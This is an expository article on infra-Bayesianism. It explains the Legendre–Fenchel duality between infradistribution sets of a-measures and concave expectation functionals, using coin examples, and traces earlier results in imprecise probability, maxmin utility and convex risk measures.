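# The duality between infradistribution sets and concave expectation functionals

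## Two ways to write down a worst-case belief

An infradistribution is a generalised probability distribution for an agent that prepares for the worst case. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the idea in August 2020 as the basic object of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true one. As a set, an infradistribution is roughly all the probability distributions that the agent cannot rule out. As a function, it maps each possible schedule of payoffs to the expected payoff under the least favourable of those distributions. By a theorem of convex analysis, each form can be recovered from the other. Kosoy and Appel call this result LF-duality, after Adrien-Marie Legendre and Werner Fenchel.

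### A coin with an uncertain bias

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent has no probability distribution over the values in that range, not even a uniform one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

A single number determines a probability distribution on two outcomes, so the set form of this belief is the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. Kosoy gave a similar example, with the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, when she explained the theory on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research.

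For the function form, let f be a payoff function: the agent receives f(H) if the coin lands heads and f(T) if it lands tails. For a given p the expected payoff is p·f(H) + (1−p)·f(T). As p moves along the interval this number changes at a constant rate, so it is smallest at one of the two ends. The worst-case expectation is therefore

h(f) = the smaller of 0.4·f(H) + 0.6·f(T) and 0.7·f(H) + 0.3·f(T).

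A ticket that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected payoff of 0.4 under one candidate and 0.7 under the other, so its value is 0.4. A ticket that pays 1 on tails and nothing on heads has expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.3, so its value is 0.3. The two tickets together pay 1 whatever happens, so h of the combined payoff is 1, but their separate values add up to only 0.7. So h is not linear, unlike an ordinary expected value. The separate values add up to less because the heads ticket does worst when p is 0.4 and the tails ticket does worst when p is 0.7, and the coin cannot have both biases at once.

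Half of each ticket pays 0.5 for certain, so its value is 0.5, while the average of the two separate values is 0.35. A function is concave if its value at a mixture is never below the same mixture of its values. The function h is concave because it is the smaller of two linear expressions, so hedging never gives a lower value than the average of the separate bets. The graph of h has two flat faces, which meet along the payoffs with f(H) = f(T), where the bias of the coin makes no difference.

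Now suppose that someone knows h but not the interval. Every value of h puts a limit on p, since no admissible p can give an expected payoff below the worst case. The heads ticket has the value 0.4, so p is at least 0.4. The tails ticket has the value 0.3, so 1−p is at least 0.3 and p is at most 0.7. These two payoffs recover the interval, and the others add no further limit. This is a simple case of LF-duality, and doing the same is harder when the outcomes form a continuum.

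### Why anyone wanted worst-case beliefs

Appel and Kosoy signed their first account of the theory, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), as Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa. According to that account, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote everything up.

The theory of infradistributions started from a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent begins with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its surroundings, and a prior, which assigns a credence to each hypothesis. If the true description is on the list and has positive credence, theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. The guarantee does not hold when the true description is missing from the list, a situation learning theorists call non-realizable.

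How much this matters depends on the case, as Brittany Gelb illustrates in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Her agent watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent flips of one coin with an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Its forecast for heads is then (number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If they come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast never settles. At the end of a long block, the agent assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that never occurs in the next block, and its forecast stays wrong for longer each time.

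Adding more hypotheses does not solve the problem. An agent can compute only with hypotheses simpler than itself, and the real world contains the agent along with much else, so Kosoy and Appel treat the non-realizable case as the normal one. The agent can still hope to learn some property of the world. Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. The matching belief is the set of all distributions that assign probability one to those zeros, with no constraint on the other bits.

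Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't stay Bayesian and spread a prior over the members of the set. She answered that averaging turns the set back into a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the bits that the agent knows nothing about. Because every such distribution must be simple enough to compute, the Bayesian ends up with a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". In the coin example, a prior spread evenly over the interval from 0.4 to 0.7 averages out to p = 0.55. The two tickets are then worth 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to exactly 1, and the function becomes linear.

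Gelb also gives an example where the difference costs money. A powerful predictor, Omega, picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". The player may bet on the answer, gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer has no influence on the truth, so the bet looks favourable to him. But he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one he has wrong. His expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents a round. Ingrid, whose belief is the set of all the distributions that Bob might have picked, declines because every way of betting has a negative worst case.

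But Ingrid would also turn down the bet if the questions came up at random, even though it would then earn her 5 cents a round on average. Worst-case reasoning guarantees a minimum result, and whether that guarantee is worth the forgone gains depends on how likely it is that somebody like Omega is choosing the questions.

### Measures, functions and the pairing between them

When there may be more than two outcomes, they form a space X, which for now is a compact metric space. "Metric" means that any two points have a distance. "Compact" means that every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence converging to a point of X, which rules out sequences that run off to infinity or converge to a point missing from X. Any finite set is compact, and so are the interval from 0 to 1 and the space of infinite bit strings, but the whole real line is not. A payoff function f on X is continuous if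 we can keep the change in f(x) as small as we like by moving x a small enough distance. The continuous real functions on X form the space C(X), and the distance between two of them is the largest gap between their values at the same point.

A measure gives each region of X a non-negative weight, and the weight of separate regions combined is the sum of their weights. A probability distribution is a measure with total weight 1. A signed measure may also give some regions negative weight. Integrating f against a signed measure m produces a number, m(f). With finitely many outcomes, m(f) is the sum of each outcome's weight times its payoff. If m is a probability distribution, m(f) is the ordinary expected payoff.

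The duality depends on treating m and f alike in the expression m(f). The expression defines a map from functions to numbers when m is fixed, and a map from measures to numbers when f is fixed. Both maps are linear, and both are continuous under the right notion of convergence for measures, which is weak convergence: measures m₁, m₂, … converge weakly to m if mₙ(f) approaches m(f) for every bounded continuous f. For example, distributions that put all their weight on the point 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, and so on converge weakly to the one that puts all its weight on 1. They would not converge to it under a stricter notion that compares the weights of every region, because none of them gives the point 1 any weight.

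The worst-case rule h is a functional, meaning a function that takes functions as inputs and returns numbers. It is monotone, meaning that raising the payoff at some outcomes without lowering it at any never lowers h. It is also Lipschitz, meaning that h changes by at most a constant times the largest change in the payoff at any outcome. For the coin the constant is 1, so if no payoff changes by more than 0.1, neither does h.

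A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its members, and closed if it contains all its limit points. The set containing only the biases 0.4 and 0.7 would give the coin the same h as the whole interval, and so would the interval without its end points. Requiring the set to be closed and convex removes this ambiguity. A hyperplane is the flat surface on which a linear expression takes one fixed value (a line in the plane, a plane in ordinary space), and it cuts the space into two half-spaces. A closed convex set is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. The limits "at least 0.4" and "at most 0.7" were two such half-spaces, and each came from a payoff function.

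### Beliefs with a guaranteed part

The members of Kosoy and Appel's sets are more general than probability distributions. Each member is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number, and its value for a payoff function f is m(f) + b. The number b is utility that the agent gets whatever the payoff function. The total weight of m need not be 1. If m has no negative weight and b is at least 0, the pair is called an a-measure, short for affine measure. (The 2020 version of the theorem also admits certain pairs with signed measures.) *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) writes the pair as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution and λ is the total weight, so its value is λ times the expected payoff under μ, plus b.

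Updating on evidence creates such pairs. When an observation rules out some outcomes, m keeps only its weight on the outcomes that remain, and b increases by the payoff the agent had expected from the others. Kosoy and Appel needed to track both quantities because updating each distribution separately, and discarding the rest of this information, can lead an agent to abandon the plan it judged best beforehand.

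The extra term allows beliefs that no set of plain distributions can express. Return to the coin and take a belief with two a-measures. One is the distribution with p = 0.4, with b = 0. The other has weight 0.5 on heads, no weight on tails, and b = 0.5, as if there were an even chance that the matter is already settled at utility 1 and the coin otherwise lands heads. The worst-case rule is now

h(f) = the smaller of 0.4·f(H) + 0.6·f(T) and 0.5·f(H) + 0.5.

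A ticket paying 0.5 on tails has the value 0.3, and a ticket paying 1 on tails has the value 0.5, which is less than twice as much. With a set of plain distributions, the value would exactly double, because doubling a payoff doubles its expected value under every distribution and so doubles the smallest expected value.

### The theorem in outline

Given a set H of pairs, the functional is

h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in H,

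where the infimum is the smallest value, or the limit that the values approach from above if there is no smallest. For an infradistribution, h is concave and monotone, it changes little when the payoff changes little (versions of the theorem differ on the exact requirement), and it satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The last two conditions fix the scale: a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1.

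LF-duality also includes the converse, that every functional h with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution set. That set contains every pair (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every payoff function f, and this is the same method that recovered the coin's interval. Each payoff function defines one hyperplane in the space of pairs, and the set consists of the pairs that lie on or above all of them. The convex conjugate, also known as the Legendre–Fenchel transform, expresses this construction in a single formula.

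The set recovered from the functional can be larger than the original. Adding the pair "fair coin, b = 0.2" to the belief about the coin changes no worst case, because the fair coin with b = 0 is already in the set and always gives a lower value. The recipe includes every pair that changes no worst case, and Kosoy and Appel call this enlargement upper completion. If payoffs can be any real numbers, the complete set for the coin consists of all pairs with p between 0.4 and 0.7 and b at least 0. Without this convention, many different sets would share one functional, so the correspondence could not be one to one.

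An ordinary probability distribution is the case in which h is linear. Kosoy told AXRP that she finds the functional form more elegant than the set form. She described probability distributions as gadgets for taking expected values. Classical probability theory requires the gadget to be linear, while infra-Bayesianism requires only that it be monotone and concave.

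## Convex duality and sets of probabilities before 2020

LF-duality combines Hahn–Banach separation, the Riesz representation theorem and the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, all of which were in textbooks long before infra-Bayesianism. Statisticians, economists and financial mathematicians had already used them to match worst-case functionals with sets of probabilities, and some of those matches include a term that behaves just like b.

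### Cutting off a point with a payoff function

The coin's chance of heads lay between 0.4 and 0.7. Take a candidate outside that interval, say p = 0.8. The ticket that pays 1 on tails has an expected payoff of 0.2 under this candidate and at least 0.3 under every member of the interval, so a threshold of 0.25 separates the candidate from the set. By the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, the same kind of cut exists in infinite dimensions. If A is a closed convex set and x is a point outside it, there are a continuous linear functional φ and a number c such that φ(x) < c, while φ(a) ≥ c for every a in A. (The space must be locally convex, which holds for C(X) and for signed measures under weak convergence.)

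For signed measures under weak convergence, every continuous linear functional has the form m ↦ m(f) for some f in C(X), so the cut always comes from a payoff function. In the opposite direction, the Riesz representation theorem states that when X is compact, every continuous linear functional on C(X) has the form f ↦ m(f) for exactly one finite signed measure m. If the functional is monotone, m has no negative weight, and the functional's value at the constant payoff 1 is the total weight of m. Monotone linear functionals that send 1 to 1 therefore correspond one-to-one to probability distributions.

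The theorem fails for bounded continuous functions on a non-compact space. It also fails for bounded functions that need not be continuous, where linear functionals correspond to finitely additive measures. Under such a measure, the measure of a union of finitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their measures, but this can fail for infinitely many sets. Several of the older theorems below use finitely additive probabilities.

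### The convex conjugate

Take a convex function F on the real line and a slope k. Among the straight lines with slope k that never rise above the graph of F, the highest is y = kx − F*(k), where

F*(k) = the supremum over x of kx − F(x).

The function F* is the convex conjugate of F. For F(x) = eˣ − 1 and k = 2, 2x − eˣ + 1 is largest at x = ln 2, where it equals 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386. The line y = 2x − 0.386 touches the graph at that point and stays below it everywhere else. For a general positive slope k, the same calculation gives F*(k) = k ln k − k + 1. For a negative slope, F*(k) is infinite, because kx grows without limit as x goes to −∞ while F(x) approaches −1.

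On a general space V, the slopes are the elements of the dual space, the continuous linear functionals on V. The conjugate is F*(m) = the supremum over f of m(f) − F(f), and conjugating again gives F**(f) = the supremum over m of m(f) − F*(m). So F** is the upper envelope of the hyperplanes that lie on or below F. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a function F that is finite somewhere and never takes the value −∞ satisfies F** = F exactly when it is convex and lower semicontinuous, meaning that its epigraph, the region on or above its graph, is convex and closed.

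Both conditions are necessary. The function F(x) = ||x| − 1| is not convex, since it is 0 at −1 and 1 but rises to 1 between them. Any straight line below its graph is at most 0 between −1 and 1, so F** is 0 on that whole interval. A function that is 0 on an open interval and infinite elsewhere is convex, but its double conjugate is also 0 at the two end points. Double conjugation thus fills the gap in the first case and adds the end points in the second, the same changes that turned the coin's two-point set and its interval without end points into the closed interval.

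The theorem follows from Hahn–Banach separation. Suppose F is finite at f, and choose a height t slightly below F(f). The point (f, t) lies outside the epigraph, which is closed and convex, so some hyperplane separates the two. This hyperplane can't be vertical, because the epigraph contains (f, F(f)), directly above (f, t). It is therefore the graph of g ↦ m(g) − c for some slope m, and it runs below F everywhere but above t at f. So F**(f) is greater than t, for every t below F(f). (Points where F is infinite need one more step.)

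Conjugating three times gives the same result as conjugating once, F*** = F*. The transform therefore pairs the lower semicontinuous convex functions on a space one to one with those on its dual, as Willerton (2014) explains in *Enrichment and the Legendre-Fenchel Transform II*. It also reverses order, so a larger F has a smaller F*. Willerton strengthens this to an equality of distances. For convex functions F and G, the largest amount by which F exceeds G equals the largest amount by which G* exceeds F*.

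### The least b for a given measure

Infradistributions need the transform for concave functionals. The set for h contains the pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff function f, so the least b allowed for m is

b(m) = the supremum over f of h(f) − m(f).

Two changes of sign turn this into an ordinary conjugate. Let F(f) = −h(−f), which is convex because h is concave. Then F*(m) is the supremum of m(f) + h(−f), and writing −f for f gives the formula for b(m). Applying Fenchel–Moreau to F and undoing the signs gives

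h(f) = the infimum over m of m(f) + b(m).

If h is finite on all of C(X), monotone and concave, then it has the continuity that Fenchel–Moreau requires. *Convex Increasing Functionals on $C_b(X)$ Spaces* (Delbaen, 2022) gives the short proof for convex functionals. If f and g differ by at most ε everywhere, then h(g) lies between h(f − ε) and h(f + ε) because h is monotone. The function c ↦ h(f + c) is concave in one real variable and therefore continuous, so both bounds approach h(f) as ε shrinks to 0.

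Monotonicity also rules out signed measures. Suppose h(0) = 0 and m gives negative weight somewhere. Then some payoff f ≥ 0 has m(f) < 0. For every a > 0, monotonicity gives h(af) ≥ 0, so b(m) ≥ −a·m(f), which grows without limit as a does. No finite b is therefore large enough for m. This argument requires arbitrarily large payoffs, so signed measures reappear in the 2020 version of the theorem, where payoffs stay between 0 and 1.

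Delbaen describes the duality as classical when the space is compact. He also studies the closed convex set of pairs (μ, t) with t ≥ F*(μ), where μ is a non-negative measure and t is a non-negative number. After the change of sign, this set is the set form of an infradistribution without the condition h(1) = 1.

### Functionals that match plain sets of probabilities

In his 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley based his theory of imprecise probability on betting prices. An agent's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price the agent will pay for it. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) sets out Walley's consistency test. The test considers every combination of trades in which the agent buys finitely many gambles, in any amounts, at the stated prices, and sells at most one gamble at the agent's own buying price. The prices are coherent if no such combination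 guarantees a loss of at least some fixed positive amount.

Suppose the agent offers 0.4 for the heads ticket and 0.3 for the tails ticket, but only 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 in either case. If the agent buys the first two for 0.7 and sells the third for 0.6, the payoffs cancel and the agent loses 0.1, so the prices are incoherent. Bruno de Finetti's older test for precise probabilities differs only in allowing any number of sales, which forces the prices to be linear.

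By Walley's lower envelope theorem, a lower prevision is coherent exactly when it is the minimum of the expected values under some set of finitely additive probabilities. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) gives the canonical choice of set, which contains every linear prevision whose value is at least the lower prevision on every gamble. Pelessoni and Vicig value envelope theorems because results about the simpler linear functions then yield results about the lower envelopes.

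Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the same functionals from axioms about preferences in 1989. Under their two main axioms, mixing each of two options with the same certain payoff never reverses the agent's preference between them, and a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. An agent's preferences satisfy these and some more routine axioms exactly when the agent has a utility function u and a closed convex set of probabilities, and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.

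In probability theory, Shige Peng used his nonlinear expectations to study random processes with uncertain volatility. His sublinear expectations are monotone, preserve constants and scale with the payoff, and the expectation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the expectations. Each sublinear expectation is the supremum of a family of linear expectations. The formula −E(−f) converts between Peng's best-case functionals and Walley's worst-case ones.

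After the change of sign, all three theories use functionals with h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c for every a ≥ 0 and every constant c. The formula for b(m) shows why a plain set of probabilities is enough for them:

- If h(af) = a·h(f), multiplying f by a multiplies h(f) − m(f) by a. The supremum of these values must then be 0 or infinite, so each m is either in the set at no cost or excluded.
- If h(c) = c for every constant c, then b(m) is at least c·(1 − m(1)) for every c, positive or negative. This is unbounded unless m has total mass 1.

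Kosoy and Appel call a belief of this kind crisp.

### Penalties in place of sets

Scaling is a doubtful requirement in finance, because a position ten times as large can be more than ten times as hard to sell. In 2002 Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied dropped it and defined convex risk measures. A risk measure ρ(X) is the amount of cash that would make the position X acceptable to a regulator. It is convex, it falls when the position improves, and adding m in cash lowers it by exactly m. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, restate Föllmer and Schied's theorem:

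ρ(X) = the supremum over Q of Q(−X) − α(Q), where α(Q) = the supremum over X of Q(−X) − ρ(X).

Here Q ranges over finitely additive probabilities, and the penalty α may be infinite. If h = −ρ, then α(Q) is the supremum of h(X) − Q(X), which is the formula for the least b. So Föllmer and Schied's penalty is the least b, restricted to measures of total mass 1.

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini found the counterpart for preferences in 2006. They weakened Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom on mixing options with a guaranteed payoff. Under the weaker axiom, replacing that payoff with another guaranteed payoff at the same weight cannot reverse a preference, but changing the weight can. The resulting variational preferences rank an option f by the minimum over Q of Q(u(f)) + c(Q), where c is convex and lower semicontinuous and has minimum 0. If c is 0 on a set and infinite outside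 it, this reduces to maxmin expected utility. Owari (2013), in *A Robust Version of Convex Integral Functionals*, studies investors who maximise a criterion of the same form and interprets the penalty c(Q) as a measure of how unlikely the model Q is. A high penalty raises a model's total, so that model is seldom the worst case.

The best-known penalty is relative entropy. Fix a distribution P and let

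h(f) = −ln P(e^(−f)).

This functional is monotone and concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(f + c) = h(f) + c. The relative entropy of Q to P is the sum over outcomes of Q(x)·ln(Q(x)/P(x)), written R(Q‖P). It is 0 when Q = P and positive otherwise. To find the least b for Q when there are finitely many outcomes, let P_f be the distribution that gives each outcome a weight proportional to P(x)·e^(−f(x)), which shifts probability towards the low payoffs. Writing out the logarithms gives

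h(f) − Q(f) = R(Q‖P) − R(Q‖P_f).

The last term is never negative, and choosing f so that P_f = Q makes it 0. If an outcome has probability 0 under Q but positive probability under P, the term only approaches 0 as the payoff at that outcome grows. Therefore, the supremum over f, which is the least b for Q, is R(Q‖P). By the same identity, Q(f) + R(Q‖P) is smallest when Q = P_f, so P_f is the worst case for f.

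Now let P be a fair coin and f the ticket that pays 1 on heads. Directly, h(f) = −ln(0.5·e⁻¹ + 0.5), which is about 0.380. The penalty form gives the same number as the lowest total in the last column:

| Chance of heads under Q | Expected payoff | Least b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.468 |
| 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.782 |

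The ticket is worth 0.0488 at a tenth of the stake, close to its expected payoff of 0.05, but only 0.6931 at ten times the stake. A distribution that rules out heads carries a penalty of ln 2, about 0.6931, so no heads ticket can be worth more than that, however large its prize. A plain set of probabilities can't produce this pattern because its values scale with the stake. The functional h still meets every condition for an infradistribution on a two-point space, and economists and financial mathematicians were using it long before 2020.

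Researchers in imprecise probability had taken the same step. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, written when convex risk measures were still recent, Pelessoni and Vicig change Walley's test by requiring the stakes of the purchases to add up to the stake of the sale. On a linear space that contains the constants, the prices that pass this test are exactly the monotone, concave functionals with h(f + c) = h(f) + c. A generalised envelope theorem represents them by probabilities with a penalty α(P). Pelessoni and Vicig also recommend the condition h(0) = 0, calling it "at least weird" to give a certain payoff of zero any other value.

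### Total mass below and above 1

An a-measure may have any total mass, but Föllmer and Schied's theorem covers only measures of mass 1. El Karoui and Ravanelli relaxed this restriction in 2007 because a regulator sets aside money today against a position that pays out later, and a dollar paid later is worth at most a dollar now. Adding m dollars to the future position should therefore lower the required reserve by at most m. In terms of h = −ρ, this means h(f + m) ≤ h(f) + m for m ≥ 0. They call such risk measures cash-subadditive and prove that each corresponds to a penalty on measures of total mass at most 1.

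The new axiom excludes masses above 1 by another scaling argument. It implies h(−c) ≥ −c for c ≥ 0, so the least b for m is at least c·(m(1) − 1) for every c ≥ 0, which is unbounded if m(1) > 1. For the rest of the theorem, El Karoui and Ravanelli add one outcome to the space, which they interpret as default. Placing the missing 0.3 on default turns a measure with mass 0.7 into a probability distribution. They extend h to the larger space by assigning the value h(f − x) + x to the payoff that equals f without default and x with default. The extended functional satisfies Föllmer and Schied's axioms, and restricting Föllmer and Schied's theorem to payoffs with x = 0 gives the result.

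This covers the belief about the coin from the first section, because that belief's functional is minus a cash-subadditive risk measure. No set of plain distributions could express that belief. *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* (2015) uses the representation by "subprobabilities" as a known result and builds on it.

Cash-subadditive measures still do not fully match infradistributions, because their definition does not require h(1) = 1. Suppose a regulator knows only that the discount factor lies between 0.9 and 0.95. In the worst case, a certain receipt of 100 is worth 90 today and a certain debt of 100 costs 95. Then h(1) = 0.9, and dividing h by 0.9 restores the normalisation. But this also changes the range of the masses from 0.9–0.95 to 1–1.056 (approximately), which the 2007 theorem does not cover. In another of El Karoui and Ravanelli's examples, the risk measure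 is the price of insurance against losses, calculated as the discounted expected value of the shortfall. A certain gain then has value 0, so h(1) = h(0) and rescaling cannot make h(1) = 1.

Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015), in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, removed the limit on mass. They represent an increasing convex functional as the maximum of μ(f) minus its conjugate at μ, where μ is a non-negative measure of any finite mass. Their theorem requires a condition that keeps mass from escaping to infinity, which always holds on a compact space. The published theorem therefore already contained the representation of h by a-measures for payoffs of any size on a compact space, five years before LF-duality.

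### What was new in 2020

Kosoy and Appel called their first three theorems, which use convex analysis to study sets that share the same expectations, fairly elementary and thought someone had probably already proved them in greater generality. They developed the ideas independently and learned of imprecise probability and Peng's work only afterwards. They named two contributions as original, the link to reinforcement learning and the extra data they attach to probability distributions to get a dynamically consistent update rule (one that never makes the agent abandon its earlier plan). According to them, imprecise probability had not gone beyond crisp beliefs.

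Contrary to that account, Pelessoni and Vicig had already attached penalties to probabilities within imprecise probability itself, and work on risk measures had extended to measures with total mass below and above 1.

The update rule also has a precedent. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) define Bayesian updates that fix what the agent would receive if the observed event had not happened and rank the remaining choices by the original preference. For sets of priors, they define a maximum likelihood rule, which keeps the priors that gave the event the highest probability. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* contrasts their approach with the other widely supported one, which updates every prior. Kosoy later acknowledged that the correct rule appears in the 1993 paper in an equivalent form, as orderings of actions, without a-measures or functionals. She then described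 the main novelty as the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

Still, none of these authors used the penalty exactly as Kosoy and Appel did. When Pelessoni and Vicig condition on an event B, each probability P becomes P(·|B) and its penalty becomes α(P)/P(B). This rescales each probability to mass 1 separately, so the masses no longer show which probabilities had made B likely. Kosoy and Appel keep that information in the mass of each a-measure, then apply a single normalisation to the whole set.

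The 2020 theorem also has a domain that the earlier representation theorems do not cover. Kosoy and Appel set h(f) = −∞ whenever f takes a value outside [0, 1]. The constant payoff 2 then has a lower value than the constant payoff 1, so h is not monotone on all of C(X), and the theorem of Cheridito and colleagues does not apply. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem still applies, but the conjugate is now finite for some signed measures, and Kosoy and Appel had to work out which pairs (m, b) to admit and which of them make no difference to any expectation.

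## The first version, August 2020: which sets give the same expectations

The one-to-one correspondence requires a single set for each functional. Diffractor and Vanessa made this one of three requirements for their theory: any two distinct hypotheses must behave differently in some relevant respect. They posted their first version of the theorem on 27 August 2020. Its payoff functions belong to C(X,[0,1]), the continuous functions from a compact metric space X to [0,1]. This range suits an agent with a bounded utility function, because any such function can be shifted and rescaled to fit it.

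### An example small enough to draw

Let X have a single point. A payoff function is then a number t between 0 and 1, a signed measure is a number m of either sign, and the value of the pair (m, b) is mt + b. Each pair is a point in the plane, with m on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The geometry is the same as in larger spaces, although the example is odd as a belief, since only one outcome can happen and the agent is unsure only about how much the payoff counts and how much utility is already guaranteed.

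Start with the two pairs (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Their values are 2t and (t + 1)/2, which are equal at t = 1/3, so

h(t) = the smaller of 2t and (t + 1)/2.

The graph of h rises from 0 with slope 2 until t = 1/3, where h is 2/3, and then with slope 1/2 until t = 1. So h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, as the definition of an infradistribution requires.

### Filling in the hull and the boundary

The value of a mixture of two pairs is the same mixture of their values. For example, the midpoint of the two starting pairs is (1.25, 0.25), and its value at t = 0.5 is 0.875, halfway between 1 and 0.75. A mixture of two values is never below the smaller one, so adding the whole segment between the two pairs leaves h unchanged. By the same argument, replacing any set with its convex hull leaves all expectations unchanged.

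If we remove the end point (2, 0) from the segment, the value of each remaining pair at t = 0 is its b, which is positive but can be as small as we like. The infimum is still 0, although no pair attains it. Putting the end point back makes the infimum a minimum without changing its value. In general, if pairs in a set converge to (m, b), their values for any fixed f converge to m(f) + b, so the value of the limit cannot be below the infimum. This is immediate when convergence of measures means weak convergence. Kosoy and Appel first used a metric, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, and replaced it in a later correction.

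### Pairs with a negative part

The other way to enlarge a set is to take a pair M already in it and include M + M*, where M* is another pair and the sum is taken component by component. The value of M + M* is the sum of the two pairs' values. If the value of M* is at least 0 for every payoff function, the value of M + M* is never below that of M, so including the new pair changes no expectation.

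Every a-measure qualifies as M*, but so do some pairs with a signed measure. Any signed measure m splits uniquely into a positive part m⁺ and a negative part m⁻, and m⁻(1) is the total negative mass, a number at most 0. Kosoy and Appel define an sa-measure (short for signed affine measure) as a pair (m, b) with

b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0.

In an sa-measure (m, b), b is at least as large as the total negative mass of m. The sa-measures are exactly the pairs with m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1]). Every sa-measure satisfies this inequality because f ≥ 0 gives m⁺(f) ≥ 0 and f ≤ 1 gives m⁻(f) ≥ m⁻(1), so m(f) + b ≥ m⁻(1) + b ≥ 0.

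For the other direction, the payoff that is 1 wherever m is negative and 0 elsewhere has integral m⁻(1), the lowest possible for a payoff between 0 and 1. This payoff is usually discontinuous, but continuous payoffs between 0 and 1 can have integrals as close to m⁻(1) as we like. Suppose X is the interval from 0 to 1, and m has density 1 on the left half and −1 on the right half, so m⁻(1) = −0.5. Let f be 0 on the left half, rise steadily to 1 over a stretch of width w, and stay at 1 afterwards. Then m(f) = −0.5 + w/2, which approaches −0.5 as w shrinks, so if b were below 0.5, the value m(f) + b would be negative for small enough w.

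On the one-point space, the condition reduces to b ≥ 0 and m + b ≥ 0. The sa-measures fill the wedge between the rays from the origin through (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The a-measures fill only the quarter-plane with m ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. On any X, sums, non-negative multiples and limits of sa-measures are also sa-measures, so the sa-measures form a closed convex cone.

A pair such as (−1, 1) cannot be read as a probability with a guaranteed bonus. Diffractor and Vanessa compare negative measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

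### Upper completion

The upper completion of a set B consists of every sum of a pair in B and an sa-measure. For the segment in the example, it is an unbounded region with three straight edges:

| Edge | Condition on (m, b) | Payoff that gives the condition |
|---|---|---|
| From (2, 0) to the right | b ≥ 0 | t = 0 |
| From (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) | m + 3b ≥ 2 | t = 1/3 |
| From (0.5, 0.5) up and to the left | m + b ≥ 1 | t = 1 |

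Each condition has the form mt + b ≥ h(t). At t = 1/3, for example, it is m/3 + b ≥ 2/3, or m + 3b ≥ 2. The conditions for all other payoffs follow from these three because h is linear between 0 and 1/3 and between 1/3 and 1.

The pair (0, 1) is in the region, since it equals (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5). Its value is 1 for every payoff and h never exceeds 1, so including it leaves h unchanged. The pair (1, 0.2) is outside the region, and including it would lower h at t = 1/3 from 0.67 to about 0.53. Here, upper completion has added every pair that leaves h unchanged. Kosoy and Appel prove that this is always so. To do this, they first need to know which linear functionals can separate a pair from a completed set.

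### Every positive functional comes from a payoff

A positive functional is a continuous linear function φ on pairs that is at least 0 on every sa-measure. Each payoff function f gives one, namely (m, b) ↦ m(f) + b. By Theorem 1 of the August 2020 version, there are no others apart from multiples: every positive functional has the form

φ(m, b) = c·(m(f) + b), with c ≥ 0 and f in C(X,[0,1]).

The proof finds c and f by applying φ to particular pairs. Let c = φ(0, 1). If c is 0, then φ does not depend on b. For any non-negative measure m, (m, 0) is an sa-measure, and so is (−m, b) when b is at least m(1). So φ(m, 0) and −φ(m, 0) are both at least 0, which means φ(m, 0) = 0. By linearity, φ is then 0 everywhere.

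If c is positive, let δₓ be the distribution that puts all its weight on the point x, and define f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c. This function is continuous because δₓ changes continuously with x under weak convergence. It is at least 0 because (δₓ, 0) is an sa-measure. Since (−δₓ, 1) is also an sa-measure, c − c·f(x) ≥ 0, so f(x) is at most 1. Linearity and continuity then extend the formula from single points to all measures.

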